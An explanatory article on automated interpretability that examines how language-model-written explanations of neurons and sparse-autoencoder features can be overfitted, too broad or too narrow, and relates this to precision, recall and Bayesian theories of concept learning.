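# Overfitted natural-language explanations of model features and how to detect them

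## How language models are used to explain features

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what makes a component of another language model active. The description is usually a sentence or two, such as "text in Arabic script". Large models contain millions of components that might be worth describing, far more than people can study by hand, and researchers rely on machine-written descriptions when they search a model for a concept, audit its behaviour or try to change it. Because each description generalizes from a handful of examples, it can be overfitted, meaning that it matches those examples better than it matches the component's behaviour on other texts.

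### Neurons and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron computes one number in the new list by multiplying its inputs by learned weights, adding the results and passing the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. This number is the neuron's activation on that token.

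Training doesn't force a neuron to represent only one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A short description of that neuron would be wrong unless it listed all of these. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more distinct things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of those things appear at once.

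A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small second network that tries to recover these combinations. It rewrites the list of activations x at one token as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Each f(x) is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Explanation methods treat a neuron and an SAE direction alike, as a single quantity that is high on some inputs and low or zero on others, and "feature" refers to either.

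Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that activates on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among the strongest. The feature also does not activate on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different feature activates instead. So even when a feature has an obvious name, the name does not exactly describe when it activates.

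The researcher chooses how many directions the dictionary holds. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons in their main run and up to 131,072 in others. Features in larger dictionaries tend to be more specific. In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature responded to all text in base64, a code that represents computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three base64 features. One responded mostly to the letters and another mostly to the digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text.

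A model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features (Google DeepMind, 2024), though it uses only a few on any one input, so large models need large dictionaries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. At a minute per feature, one person working full time would need about 130 years to label them all. A model can also have many dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27 billion parameters.

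### From activations to a sentence

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. It used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues first ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the activations. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4, the explainer, the 20 texts with the highest activations. Each token was marked with its activation, and the explainer wrote a short explanation. A separate copy of GPT-4, the judge, then received the explanation and some texts without activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The score measured how closely these predictions matched the real activations.

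By design, the judge gets no information about the neuron except the explanation, so if its predictions are good, the explanation must contain the information needed to make them.

OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of the model. Its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 explanations, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Some of the poor scores were surely due to the neurons rather than GPT-4, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

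Later pipelines follow the same basic steps, but most now explain SAE features instead of neurons. Most also show the explainer weaker activations as well as the strongest, because the top-activating examples are a biased sample. Bricken and colleagues gave the explainer, Anthropic's Claude, 49 examples: ten from the top of the activation range, 24 from lower levels, five random ones, and ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appeared in other contexts. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples.

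Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the process cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries, at an estimated cost of about $200 per million explanations. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text and gave an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature. They marked the active tokens with double angle brackets and listed the activation strengths after each excerpt. They instructed the model to write a concise description and not to list several possible ones.

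Two papers from November 2026 illustrate current practice. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and requires a one-sentence explanation. The test texts come from a separate set of articles. Two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, each write explanations and judge the other's. *DECODE* (2026) draws 20 examples per feature, five from each quarter of the range, and collects three independent explanations with three scores each.

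### One explanation and its examples

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a real feature. The example below is abridged to five excerpts for the explainer and five for the judge, and the two lists are independent of each other.

| Shown to the explainer | Given to the judge | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| will return to about its | We needed to go back to | active |
| will contractively return | The term "regression" was | active |
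| and a return of responsibility | game species were driven | active |
| want to quickly circle back | baritone Christopher Dylan | inactive |
| were forced to retreat | except for students entering | inactive |

According to the explainer's output, the feature activates on prepositions and verbs of "directional movement or change", and these words often signal a return, a reversal or some shift "in position, state, or context".

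This explanation is reasonable, but its wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. "Return" in the third excerpt and "regression" are both nouns, so the explanation taken literally excludes them, though the judge accepted "regression" anyway. "Expressions for going back" would fit the five excerpts more closely. It would be the better explanation only if the feature is inactive on other kinds of movement, such as somebody walking across a road, and the five excerpts don't show whether it is.

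### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three forms of the judge's task are common. The original form is simulation, introduced by Bills and colleagues, in which the judge uses the explanation to predict how active the feature is on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they are unrelated. Because correlation ignores scale, a judge that predicts 5 wherever the true activation is 10, and 0 wherever it is 0, still scores 1. Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding check, in which they replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, but it took too much computation for routine use.

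Detection gives the judge a simpler task. The judge reads the explanation and a batch of short texts, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each text. The score is typically the share of correct predictions, or a variant that corrects for unequal numbers of active and inactive texts. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, introduced the method in a July 2024 post. The judge was shown 50 activating texts, spread evenly over the activation range, and 20 random inactive ones, five at a time.

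In fuzzing, the judge is given texts with some tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. EleutherAI made the incorrect examples by marking random inactive tokens in texts that activate the feature. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations, uses a variant that marks random tokens in texts where the feature is inactive. This should be an easier test, since the surrounding text can be enough to identify the incorrect examples.

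Detection and fuzzing can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was active on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct". The explainer summarized it as verbs linking a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing, where the verbs were marked and the judge could check that they fitted. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because nearly every English text contains such a verb and the explanation didn't specify which texts would activate the feature. For comparison, random explanations score about 0.51 on either task, and the median real explanation in the paper scores about 0.75.

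The two newer tasks, detection and fuzzing, are popular largely because they cost less than simulation. For 100,000 features with Llama 70B as judge, Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676, while the cheapest form of simulation costs $3,600 and the form that works without access to the judge's internal probabilities costs $18,700.

All of these scores depend on how the judge interprets the wording of an explanation. The detection prompt in the Paulo pipeline includes a worked example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the answer key, a text about a tackle and a guard is a match, but one about a defensive end is not. Perhaps "specifically" here means "for instance" and the category covers only offensive positions. Another reader could defend a different key, which would give the same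 explanation a different score.

### What people do with the explanations

The simplest use of explanations is as labels for features. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, counted 1.3 million explanations from the site's community. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents, say, medical advice will search these labels before looking at any activations. The search will miss the relevant feature if its label is too narrow, and will return features that have little to do with medicine if their labels are too broad.

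Explanations also serve as evidence in audits. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a classifier that decides whether a machine wrote a document and justifies each verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. The classifier uses only features whose explanations pass a threshold on simulation. Because it computes the verdict from activations and not from the descriptions, an explanation with the wrong scope makes the stated reason wrong without changing the verdict. A person accused of passing off machine text would find this error hard to notice. Audits can also be done without labelling features one by one. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training Claude to put its own activations into words, which helped researchers trace why an early version of one model sometimes answered English questions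 in other languages.

Researchers also use labels to pick features for steering, which means forcing a feature to a high value to push the model's output in some direction. A description of the texts that activate a feature may be a poor guide to steering, even when its scope is right. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business competition but, when amplified, makes the model write about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". In that paper, descriptions built from a feature's effect on the output generally predicted steering better than descriptions built from activating texts, but were worse at predicting activations.

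Early descriptions were often misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons as claims that a neuron is active on all and only the texts that fit the description. It found that even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident were far from faithful.

### Fitting the examples and missing the next one

Overfitting is a term from statistics, where the standard example is fitting a curve to points. For any ten points at different horizontal positions, a polynomial of degree nine or less passes through all of them. If the points came from a straight line plus measurement error, the polynomial bends to follow the error. It can swing far from the line between the points, and farther still beyond them, so it may miss an eleventh point badly. A straight line fitted to the ten points misses each of them slightly,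 and will probably miss the eleventh only slightly too.

An explainer can write an explanation that fits the examples it was shown but fails on new text, just as a curve can fit its data points and miss the next one. Paulo and colleagues report a case in which one feature received two explanations. When the explainer saw only the top-activating examples, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields one thing from another. When it saw examples from across the whole activation range, it added cushions and zones, as well as "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The first explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the second scored 0.95 and 0.93. The first presumably fit every example the explainer had seen. The feature seems to respond to the letters b-u-f-f at least as much as to the idea of protection, and the strongest examples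 happened to contain both.

The analogy has limits. A statistician can count a polynomial's coefficients and be suspicious when there are as many as there are data points, but there is no agreed way to count the freedom in an English sentence, where "or", "especially" and "except" can each accommodate another awkward example. Statisticians also routinely compare the error on the original points with the error on new ones. Explanation pipelines tend to score only new texts, so a low score could mean either that the explanation is overfitted or that it never described even the examples it was written from.

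## Ways an explanation can have the wrong scope

An explanation such as "text in Arabic script" has the right scope when the texts that fit it are exactly the texts that activate the feature. Its scope is wrong if some texts activate the feature without fitting the explanation, or if some fit the explanation without activating the feature. An explanation can have both problems at once.

### Explanations as sets of texts

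An explanation's extension is the set of texts it describes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* interprets explanations by their extensions and gives the example "years between 2000 and 2003", whose extension contains "2001", "the year before 2002" and endless other paraphrases. So in practice, researchers use a finite set of texts and check which ones belong to the extension.

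Let A be the set of texts in a corpus that activate the feature, E the set that the explanation covers, and A ∩ E the texts in both. With |A| for the number of texts in A, and so on:

recall = |A ∩ E| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ E| / |E|

Recall is the share of activating texts that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered texts that activate the feature. A useless explanation can do perfectly on either one. "Any text at all" has a recall of 1, and an explanation that quotes one activating text word for word has a precision of 1. The usual way to combine them is F1, their harmonic mean:

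F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × |A ∩ E| / (|A| + |E|)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. If precision is 1 and recall is 0.10, their ordinary average is 0.55 but F1 is 0.18.

This way of counting ignores how strongly a feature is active, and usually counts it as active at any value above zero. It also assumes that an English phrase applies to a definite set of inputs, which is often untrue, as with the American football positions above. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations of GPT-2 neurons contain the vague words "related to".

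### Four explanations of a date feature

The following example is invented, so that the right answer is known exactly. In a corpus of 1,000,000 texts, a feature is active on 1,000, namely those that use the name of a month as a date. "The court sat on 4 March" activates it and "the soldiers march at noon" does not. It is most strongly active on 100 of the 1,000, which are wedding announcements. An explainer that reads the ten top-activating examples therefore reads ten wedding announcements. Here are four explanations it might write:

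| | Explanation | Texts covered | Of these, active | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Month names used as dates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too narrow | Month names in wedding announcements | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Too broad | Words about time | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gerrymandered | January, March, October or a church's name in a wedding announcement | 60 | 40 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

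All four explanations fit all ten examples. Even the last one fits, because each announcement happens to mention one of those three months or a church. The explanations differ only on texts that the explainer wasn't given.

The explanation "month names in wedding announcements" is too narrow. It matches a subset of the activating texts, so it produces no false positives, but it misses 900 court reports, match results and other dated texts. "Words about time" is too broad. It matches every activating text, but also 9,000 others that say "yesterday" or "half past six". The two explanations have the same F1 because the first matches a tenth as many texts as it should and the second matches ten times as many.

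The last explanation is gerrymandered. Like an electoral district drawn around voters whose preferences are already known, it is drawn around the examples and follows no common principle. It covers only 60 texts, and 20 of those are wedding announcements that name a church but give no date, which don't activate the feature. It misses 960 of the 1,000 texts that do. It has the lowest F1 of the four explanations, although it fits the examples as well as the right one does.

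A fourth fault is to base the explanation on an incidental detail that the examples share but that doesn't trigger the feature. Here that would be "wedding announcements", with no mention of months. This explanation misses the same 900 texts as the narrow one and also covers at least 20 undated announcements, so its precision is at most 100/120, or 0.83. The texts it covers are neither a subset nor a superset of the activating texts. Repairing it requires recognizing that weddings are incidental, because restricting it to dated announcements produces the narrow explanation, and extending it to announcements of all kinds brings in more inactive texts.

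*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recognizes only two failures, "too generic" and "too specific". It classes an explanation built on a misleading shared detail as too generic, because some texts with the detail don't activate the feature. This works if every activating text has the detail, but an explainer usually sees only a few of those texts, and a detail shared by the strongest ones may be missing from the rest, as weddings are here. A separate category for misleading shared details is more useful to someone trying to fix an explanation.

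### The same faults in real explanations

The correct explanation of a real feature is rarely known, but a few test sentences can often expose a fault in a proposed one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tests features of Llama 3.1 8B this way. One feature, explained as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", activated just as readily on a sentence about a photographer adjusting the exposure of a sunset shot, so the explanation was too narrow. Another, explained as "references to coffee", also activated on "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the token "coff".

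An explanation can be too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature in the model Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia described as English negative contractions using "n't". The feature responded to "can't" but did not activate at all on sentences with "don't" and "won't".

An explanation can describe an incidental detail of the examples, as it did for the drinks feature that Ronge and colleagues tested. The explanation was "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but the word "coffee" alone did not activate the feature. The feature was active mainly on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". Presumably the explainer's examples mentioned cups of coffee much more often than cups of poison, so it described the contents of the cup instead of the preceding words that the feature depended on.

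Gerrymandering is harder to establish because a list can be a good explanation. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions" for a feature of Gemma 2 9B. A sentence about HTML, written to fit this label, produced zero activation. Their own explanation names the programming language Dart, its core library, a file from the Flutter toolkit, a class called "Zone", and the concepts "async" and "Future". A sentence written to fit that explanation produced an activation of 135.54, above the listed maximum of 80.59.

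The old label was clearly too broad. It is less clear whether the new one has the right scope, because the successful sentence contained almost everything on the list. "Dart" alone may have caused the activation. "Async" and "Future" also appear in other programming languages, and if the feature is inactive there, a reader who assumes that any one item on the list is enough will predict many activations that never happen.

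Some researchers now screen for lists explicitly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to filter features and their explanations. The model is instructed to give a 1 to "an unrelated list, grab bag, or unusably broad label" and a 3 to an explanation that is useful but moderately broad. A comma-separated list is acceptable only if its terms describe one unified property. The Dart list would probably pass this test, but the list of three months and a church would not. Because the rubric gives grab bags and unusably broad labels the same mark, readers can't tell from the mark alone which fault to correct.

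### An audit of 300 neurons

Individual cases show that these faults occur, but not how often. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) was an early attempt to measure their frequency. It audited a random sample of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, and were therefore supposed to be successful.

The study tested each explanation for false predictions and omissions. To find false predictions, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on those words or phrases. To find omissions, they searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fit the explanation. In their own manual check, over 95% of the test sentences were valid.

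Average precision was 0.64, average recall 0.50 and average F1 0.56. About a third of the phrases that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation didn't, and the explanation didn't cover half of what did activate it. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest.

Two of the error cases are worth describing:

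- GPT-4 explained one neuron as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers replaced each adjective in their test sentences with its opposite, so that a negligible impact on the economy became a drastic one. The neuron was about as active as before. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small, and the explanation covers half of that.
- Another explanation was "days of the week". The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days it failed to respond to were ones without "on" in front. The days were incidental, much like the coffee.

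The researchers read 100 explanations with omissions and found at least six in which the neuron was active on an antonym of the concept described. For example, a neuron explained by the word "below" was active on "above".

The paper uses an imaginary neuron to show how explanations with such high scores can be this inaccurate. The neuron is active on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001", half of which is wrong. But the simulation score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random, and the error can only show up if one of the random five contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%. Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1. This is weaker evidence against the simulation score than it seems, because every score in the sample lay between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation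 to measure a correlation with.

The precision figure is also limited because it depends on which 20 phrases GPT-3.5 produced, and those may not resemble common phrases in real text. The audit covers a 2023 explainer and single neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features, so its averages aren't a reliable estimate of the error rate of current explanations.

### Features with more than one meaning

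Most of the omissions in the audit involved neurons that were also active on words unrelated to the explanation, rather than on opposites or prepositions. These unrelated words often formed a coherent group of their own. Neurons and features with several unrelated meanings are called polysemantic, and Han and colleagues report that many SAE features are still polysemantic.

A polysemantic feature can make a good explanation score badly. Suppose the date feature were also active on 1,000 texts containing Java error messages. "Month names used as dates" would still be correct about every text it covers, but its recall would fall from 1 to 0.50 and its F1 to 0.67. It would then be too narrow by the definitions above, and Oikarinen and colleagues classify such cases the same way. The explainer may not have made a mistake, particularly if all its examples happened to be dates.

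The correct explanation of this altered feature is a list: "month names used as dates, or Java error messages". The list is not gerrymandered, because each half states a rule that holds for hundreds of texts outside the explainer's examples. "January, March, October or a church's name" has no such support. Testing the items on new texts reveals this difference, but the grammar of the explanations does not.

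*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions for each feature. The method collects about 1,000 texts that activate the feature very strongly, sorts them into five clusters by content, and has a language model describe each cluster separately. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled as possibly having a single meaning received descriptions as different as quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

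To test the descriptions, the researchers generated texts to fit each one and measured how often these activated the feature more strongly than control texts did, where 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single GPT-4 explanation. But the average over all five was only 0.65, and picking the highest of five scores would raise the result even if no description were better than the GPT-4 explanation.

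Sorting by content can also produce several narrow explanations of a feature that has one meaning. With the original date feature, it might well put weddings, court cases and football matches in separate clusters and describe each one. The method compares the descriptions and treats similar ones as a sign of a single meaning, but "dates in wedding announcements" and "dates in match reports" may not look very similar.

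### Complaints about breadth

In the audit, recall was lower than precision, so the explanations missed cases somewhat more often than they wrongly included them. Yet researchers who work with SAE features complain mostly about explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues warned in 2024 that such explanations create an illusion of understanding. In their example, a feature is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score. EleutherAI used a variant of this example to show that an explanation can be too broad or too narrow. If the feature activates on "stop" after both "don't" and "won't", then "stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

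Two years later, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* makes the same complaint more strongly, stating that explanation pipelines systematically produce descriptions with high recall and low precision. The researchers checked this informally by having language models turn some of their descriptions into regular expressions (exact search patterns) and comparing the matches with the real activations. About half of the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The other half were too broad to varying degrees. This sample is probably favourable, because a description must be about specific wording to be converted into a search pattern, which excludes features for things like sarcasm or legal reasoning.

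The same paper describes a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the explanation "the word Tom" has perfect precision and recall there. It is too broad only for texts outside the corpus, where "Tom" can appear without "Hello". Precision and recall always depend on the texts used to measure them, so a broad explanation looks exact when those texts contain no counterexamples.

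Breadth may get more attention for two reasons. Features in large dictionaries are often more specific than any everyday phrase, so the natural name for one tends to cover too much. Precision also takes more work to measure. A pipeline has already recorded which texts activate the feature, and a judge can check a sample of those to estimate recall. For precision, somebody has to search the whole corpus for texts that fit the explanation. Broad explanations therefore pass automatic scoring more easily, and people discover later, by hand, that they are too broad.

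Explanations in other forms can be too narrow instead. Gao and colleagues also generated explanations as token patterns, built from up to 16 activating texts per feature. For a feature active on words such as "pranks", "puns" and "Prankster", the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Such a pattern can cover both pranks and puns only if both were in the sample, whereas an English phrase like "jokes and mischief" covers both either way and may be too broad.

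Narrow explanations can still go unnoticed when the recorded activations are incomplete. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature with 45 examples on Neuronpedia, most of them showing the English word "the". The researchers tested the model's entire vocabulary in short template sentences and found that the feature was also active on 22 tokens that did not appear in those examples. These tokens, along with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, express location.

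## How far a few examples justify generalizing

All four explanations of the date feature fit the ten wedding announcements, so the examples alone can't show which is right. Children face the same difficulty when they learn words. Xu and Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), imagine a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, animals, Dalmatians, Max himself, spotted things, running things, all dogs except Labradors, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Yet two- and three-year-olds learn such words from a few examples, mostly without being told what the words don't refer to. Psychologists have developed a mathematical account of how a learner could do this, and it shows how broad an explanation should be, given its examples and how they were chosen.

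### Weighing hypotheses

The account goes back to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who in 1987 analysed how a learner should generalize from one example. He supposed that all the things with some property occupy a region of a mental space in which similar things lie close together. The learner knows one point in the region but not the region's boundaries. Items near that point lie inside more of the possible regions than distant items do, and Shepard derived that the probability of generalizing should fall exponentially with distance. On this view, as Navarro, Dry and Lee stress in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), people who generalize from one thing to another can tell the two apart but judge that both probably belong to the same set.

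Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, recast Shepard's theory in a form that also handles several examples, and sets that aren't regions of a space. A hypothesis h is any set of things that the concept C might cover. For a feature, each candidate explanation supplies one hypothesis, namely its extension. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after the learner has seen the examples X:

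P(h | X) = P(X | h) · P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) · P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gave to h before seeing any examples. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these examples if h is correct. The sum in the denominator runs over all hypotheses and makes the results add up to 1. To decide whether a new item y belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

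P(y ∈ C | X) = Σ P(h | X), over every h that contains y

The learner therefore never has to pick a single hypothesis. An item's probability is higher when the hypotheses that include it are more probable in total.

The likelihood depends on how the examples were chosen. Weak sampling means choosing items without regard to the concept and then labeling them, as when a child picks up toys at random and asks whether each one squeaks. The likelihood is then 1 for every hypothesis that contains all the positive examples and 0 for the rest, so examples can rule out hypotheses but can't change the relative odds of those that remain. Shepard assumed weak sampling in his analysis.

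Under strong sampling, the examples are random draws from the concept itself. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* (1998), built a theory on this assumption. If h contains |h| items, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, so for n independent draws that all lie in h:

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

A hypothesis has a likelihood of 0 if any example lies outside it. If two hypotheses both contain every example and one is half as large as the other, the smaller one has twice the likelihood after one example, four times after two and 1,024 times after ten. Tenenbaum called this the size principle.

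### The number game

The standard illustration is a guessing game with a hidden rule about numbers. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a tutorial, works through a small version with the numbers 1 to 30 and seven possible rules, all equally probable at the start. The number 10 fits four of the rules:

| Rule | Size | After 10, strong | After 10, 20 and 30, strong | After 10, 20 and 30, weak |
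|---|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers | 30 | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.333 |
| Even numbers | 15 | 0.125 | 0.008 | 0.333 |
| Numbers 1–10 | 10 | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiples of 10 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.333 |

The priors are equal, so they cancel out. After the single example 10, the likelihoods under strong sampling are 1/30, 1/15, 1/10 and 1/3, which sum to 0.533. Dividing 1/3 by that sum gives a probability of 0.625 for multiples of 10, the most probable rule. The other three rules still matter because they all include the number 2, so the probability that 2 fits the hidden rule is 0.062 + 0.125 + 0.188, or about 0.38.

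Two more examples, for a total of 10, 20 and 30, lower the chance that 2 fits the rule to about 0.01. All three numbers fit "even numbers" as well as "multiples of 10", but only three of the 15 even numbers are multiples of 10, so three random draws from the even numbers would all be multiples of 10 only once in 125 times. Psychologists call this a suspicious coincidence. Under weak sampling, the rule has no part in choosing the examples, so there is no such coincidence and the three remaining rules stay tied however many multiples of 10 the learner sees.

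### Three wedding announcements

For the date feature, suppose the candidate explanations are month names in wedding announcements (100 texts), month names used as dates (1,000 texts) and words about time (10,000 texts), with equal priors. The explainer is given three examples, all wedding announcements. Under strong sampling, the wedding hypothesis has a likelihood of (1/100)³ and the date hypothesis, which is correct, has a likelihood of (1/1,000)³, so the examples favour the wrong hypothesis by 1,000 to 1. Under weak sampling, the odds between the two are 1 to 1.

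The size principle gives the wrong answer in this example because the texts are top-activating examples, not a random sample. If we drew three texts at random from the 1,000 that activate the feature, all three would be wedding announcements only one time in 1,000. Otherwise, at least one would be something else, such as a court report, which would rule out the wedding hypothesis and leave the correct one ahead of "words about time" by 1,000 to 1. A pipeline that runs random texts through the model and keeps a random selection of those that activate the feature does sample strongly.

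The odds shift faster when the shared detail is rarer. If a fraction p of the activating texts have the detail, each example that has it multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower explanation by 1/p. For weddings, p is 0.1 and the factor is 10. For a detail found in 90% of the activating texts, the factor is only 1.11, and ten examples multiply the odds by 2.9. Ten random examples will all have such a detail 35% of the time, so even a random sample of that size often fails to reveal that an explanation misses a tenth of the feature's texts. It would almost always reveal that an explanation misses nine tenths of them.

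An explainer may not know how its examples were chosen. Navarro and colleagues handle this uncertainty by mixing the two kinds of sampling. Let θ be the probability that an example is a draw from the concept and 1 − θ the probability that it is a draw from everything, where N is the number of items in total:

P(x | h) = θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/N, if x is in h, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 1 this is strong sampling, and with θ = 0 it is weak sampling. For the date feature N is 1,000,000. Suppose the learner is extremely sceptical and sets θ to 0.001. The likelihood per example is then 0.001/100 + 0.999/1,000,000, or about 0.000011, for the wedding hypothesis. For the correct one it is 0.001/1,000 + 0.999/1,000,000, or about 0.000002. The ratio is about 5.5 for each example. After three examples the probabilities are:

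| Hypothesis | Strong (θ = 1) | Mixed (θ = 0.001) | Weak (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month names in wedding announcements | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.333 |
| Month names used as dates | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.333 |
| Words about time | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.333 |

A learner who gives strong sampling only one chance in a thousand ends up almost as confident in the wrong explanation as one who is sure of it, because the corpus is so large. A random draw from a million texts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing any particular announcement, while a draw from only the texts that fit the wedding hypothesis has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Multiplying the second figure by the one-in-a-thousand chance of strong sampling gives one in 100,000, which is still ten times the first. The chance of strong sampling, θ, would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the likelihood ratio down to 2 per example.

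Navarro and colleagues also offer a different reading of θ, which may suit corpora better. Suppose a person learns how strong beer is by drinking two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with about 4.6% alcohol. The four examples include a repeat, and all are Australian brands that the same bars serve, so they may be worth only one or two independent draws. A Belgian beer with 8.5% alcohol shouldn't be very surprising. On this reading, a learner should count n examples as θn independent draws. If θ is 0.2, ten wedding announcements count as two draws and favour the wedding hypothesis by 100 to 1. With the same θ, the mixture formula gives about ten billion to 1. Ten announcements from one newspaper, all following the same template, are much more like the beers than like independent draws, so the smaller figure is probably more sensible.

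The ideal learner in the theory averages over hypotheses, but an explainer has to write one sentence. After a single wedding announcement under strong sampling, the wedding hypothesis has a probability of 0.90, and averaging gives a dated court report about a 0.10 chance of activating the feature. An explainer that writes only the most probable hypothesis gives the court report no chance. Tenenbaum discusses a learner of this kind, which always chooses the smallest hypothesis that contains the examples. It reaches the right concept if it gets enough random examples, but generalizes far too little from only a few.

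### When people narrow their guesses

Tenenbaum tested the theory on six people, who saw dots on a screen that stood for healthy combinations of insulin and cholesterol. The instructions described the dots as random examples from a hidden rectangle, which the participants had to draw. In fact, the computer generated the dots at random to fit a number, width and height set for each trial. Each person completed 216 trials, in which the number of dots ranged from 2 to 50 and the width and height they spanned also varied.

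A learner who always chooses the smallest rectangle would draw it tightly around the dots. One who assumed weak sampling would add the same margin every time. The size principle predicts that the margin should grow with the spread of the dots and shrink with their number. With a prior that favours no particular size, the best boundary lies beyond the outermost dot by the following distance, where r is the range that n dots span along one side:

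d = r · (2^(1/(n − 1)) − 1)

The formula predicts a margin equal to the full range for two dots, 0.41 of the range for three and 0.08 for ten. Participants' margins grew with the spread of the dots and shrank with their number, but for widely spread dots they grew more slowly than predicted, which Tenenbaum attributed to the fixed size of the screen. A prior with a typical size of 5 units, in a window 24 units wide, fitted the average guesses very well.

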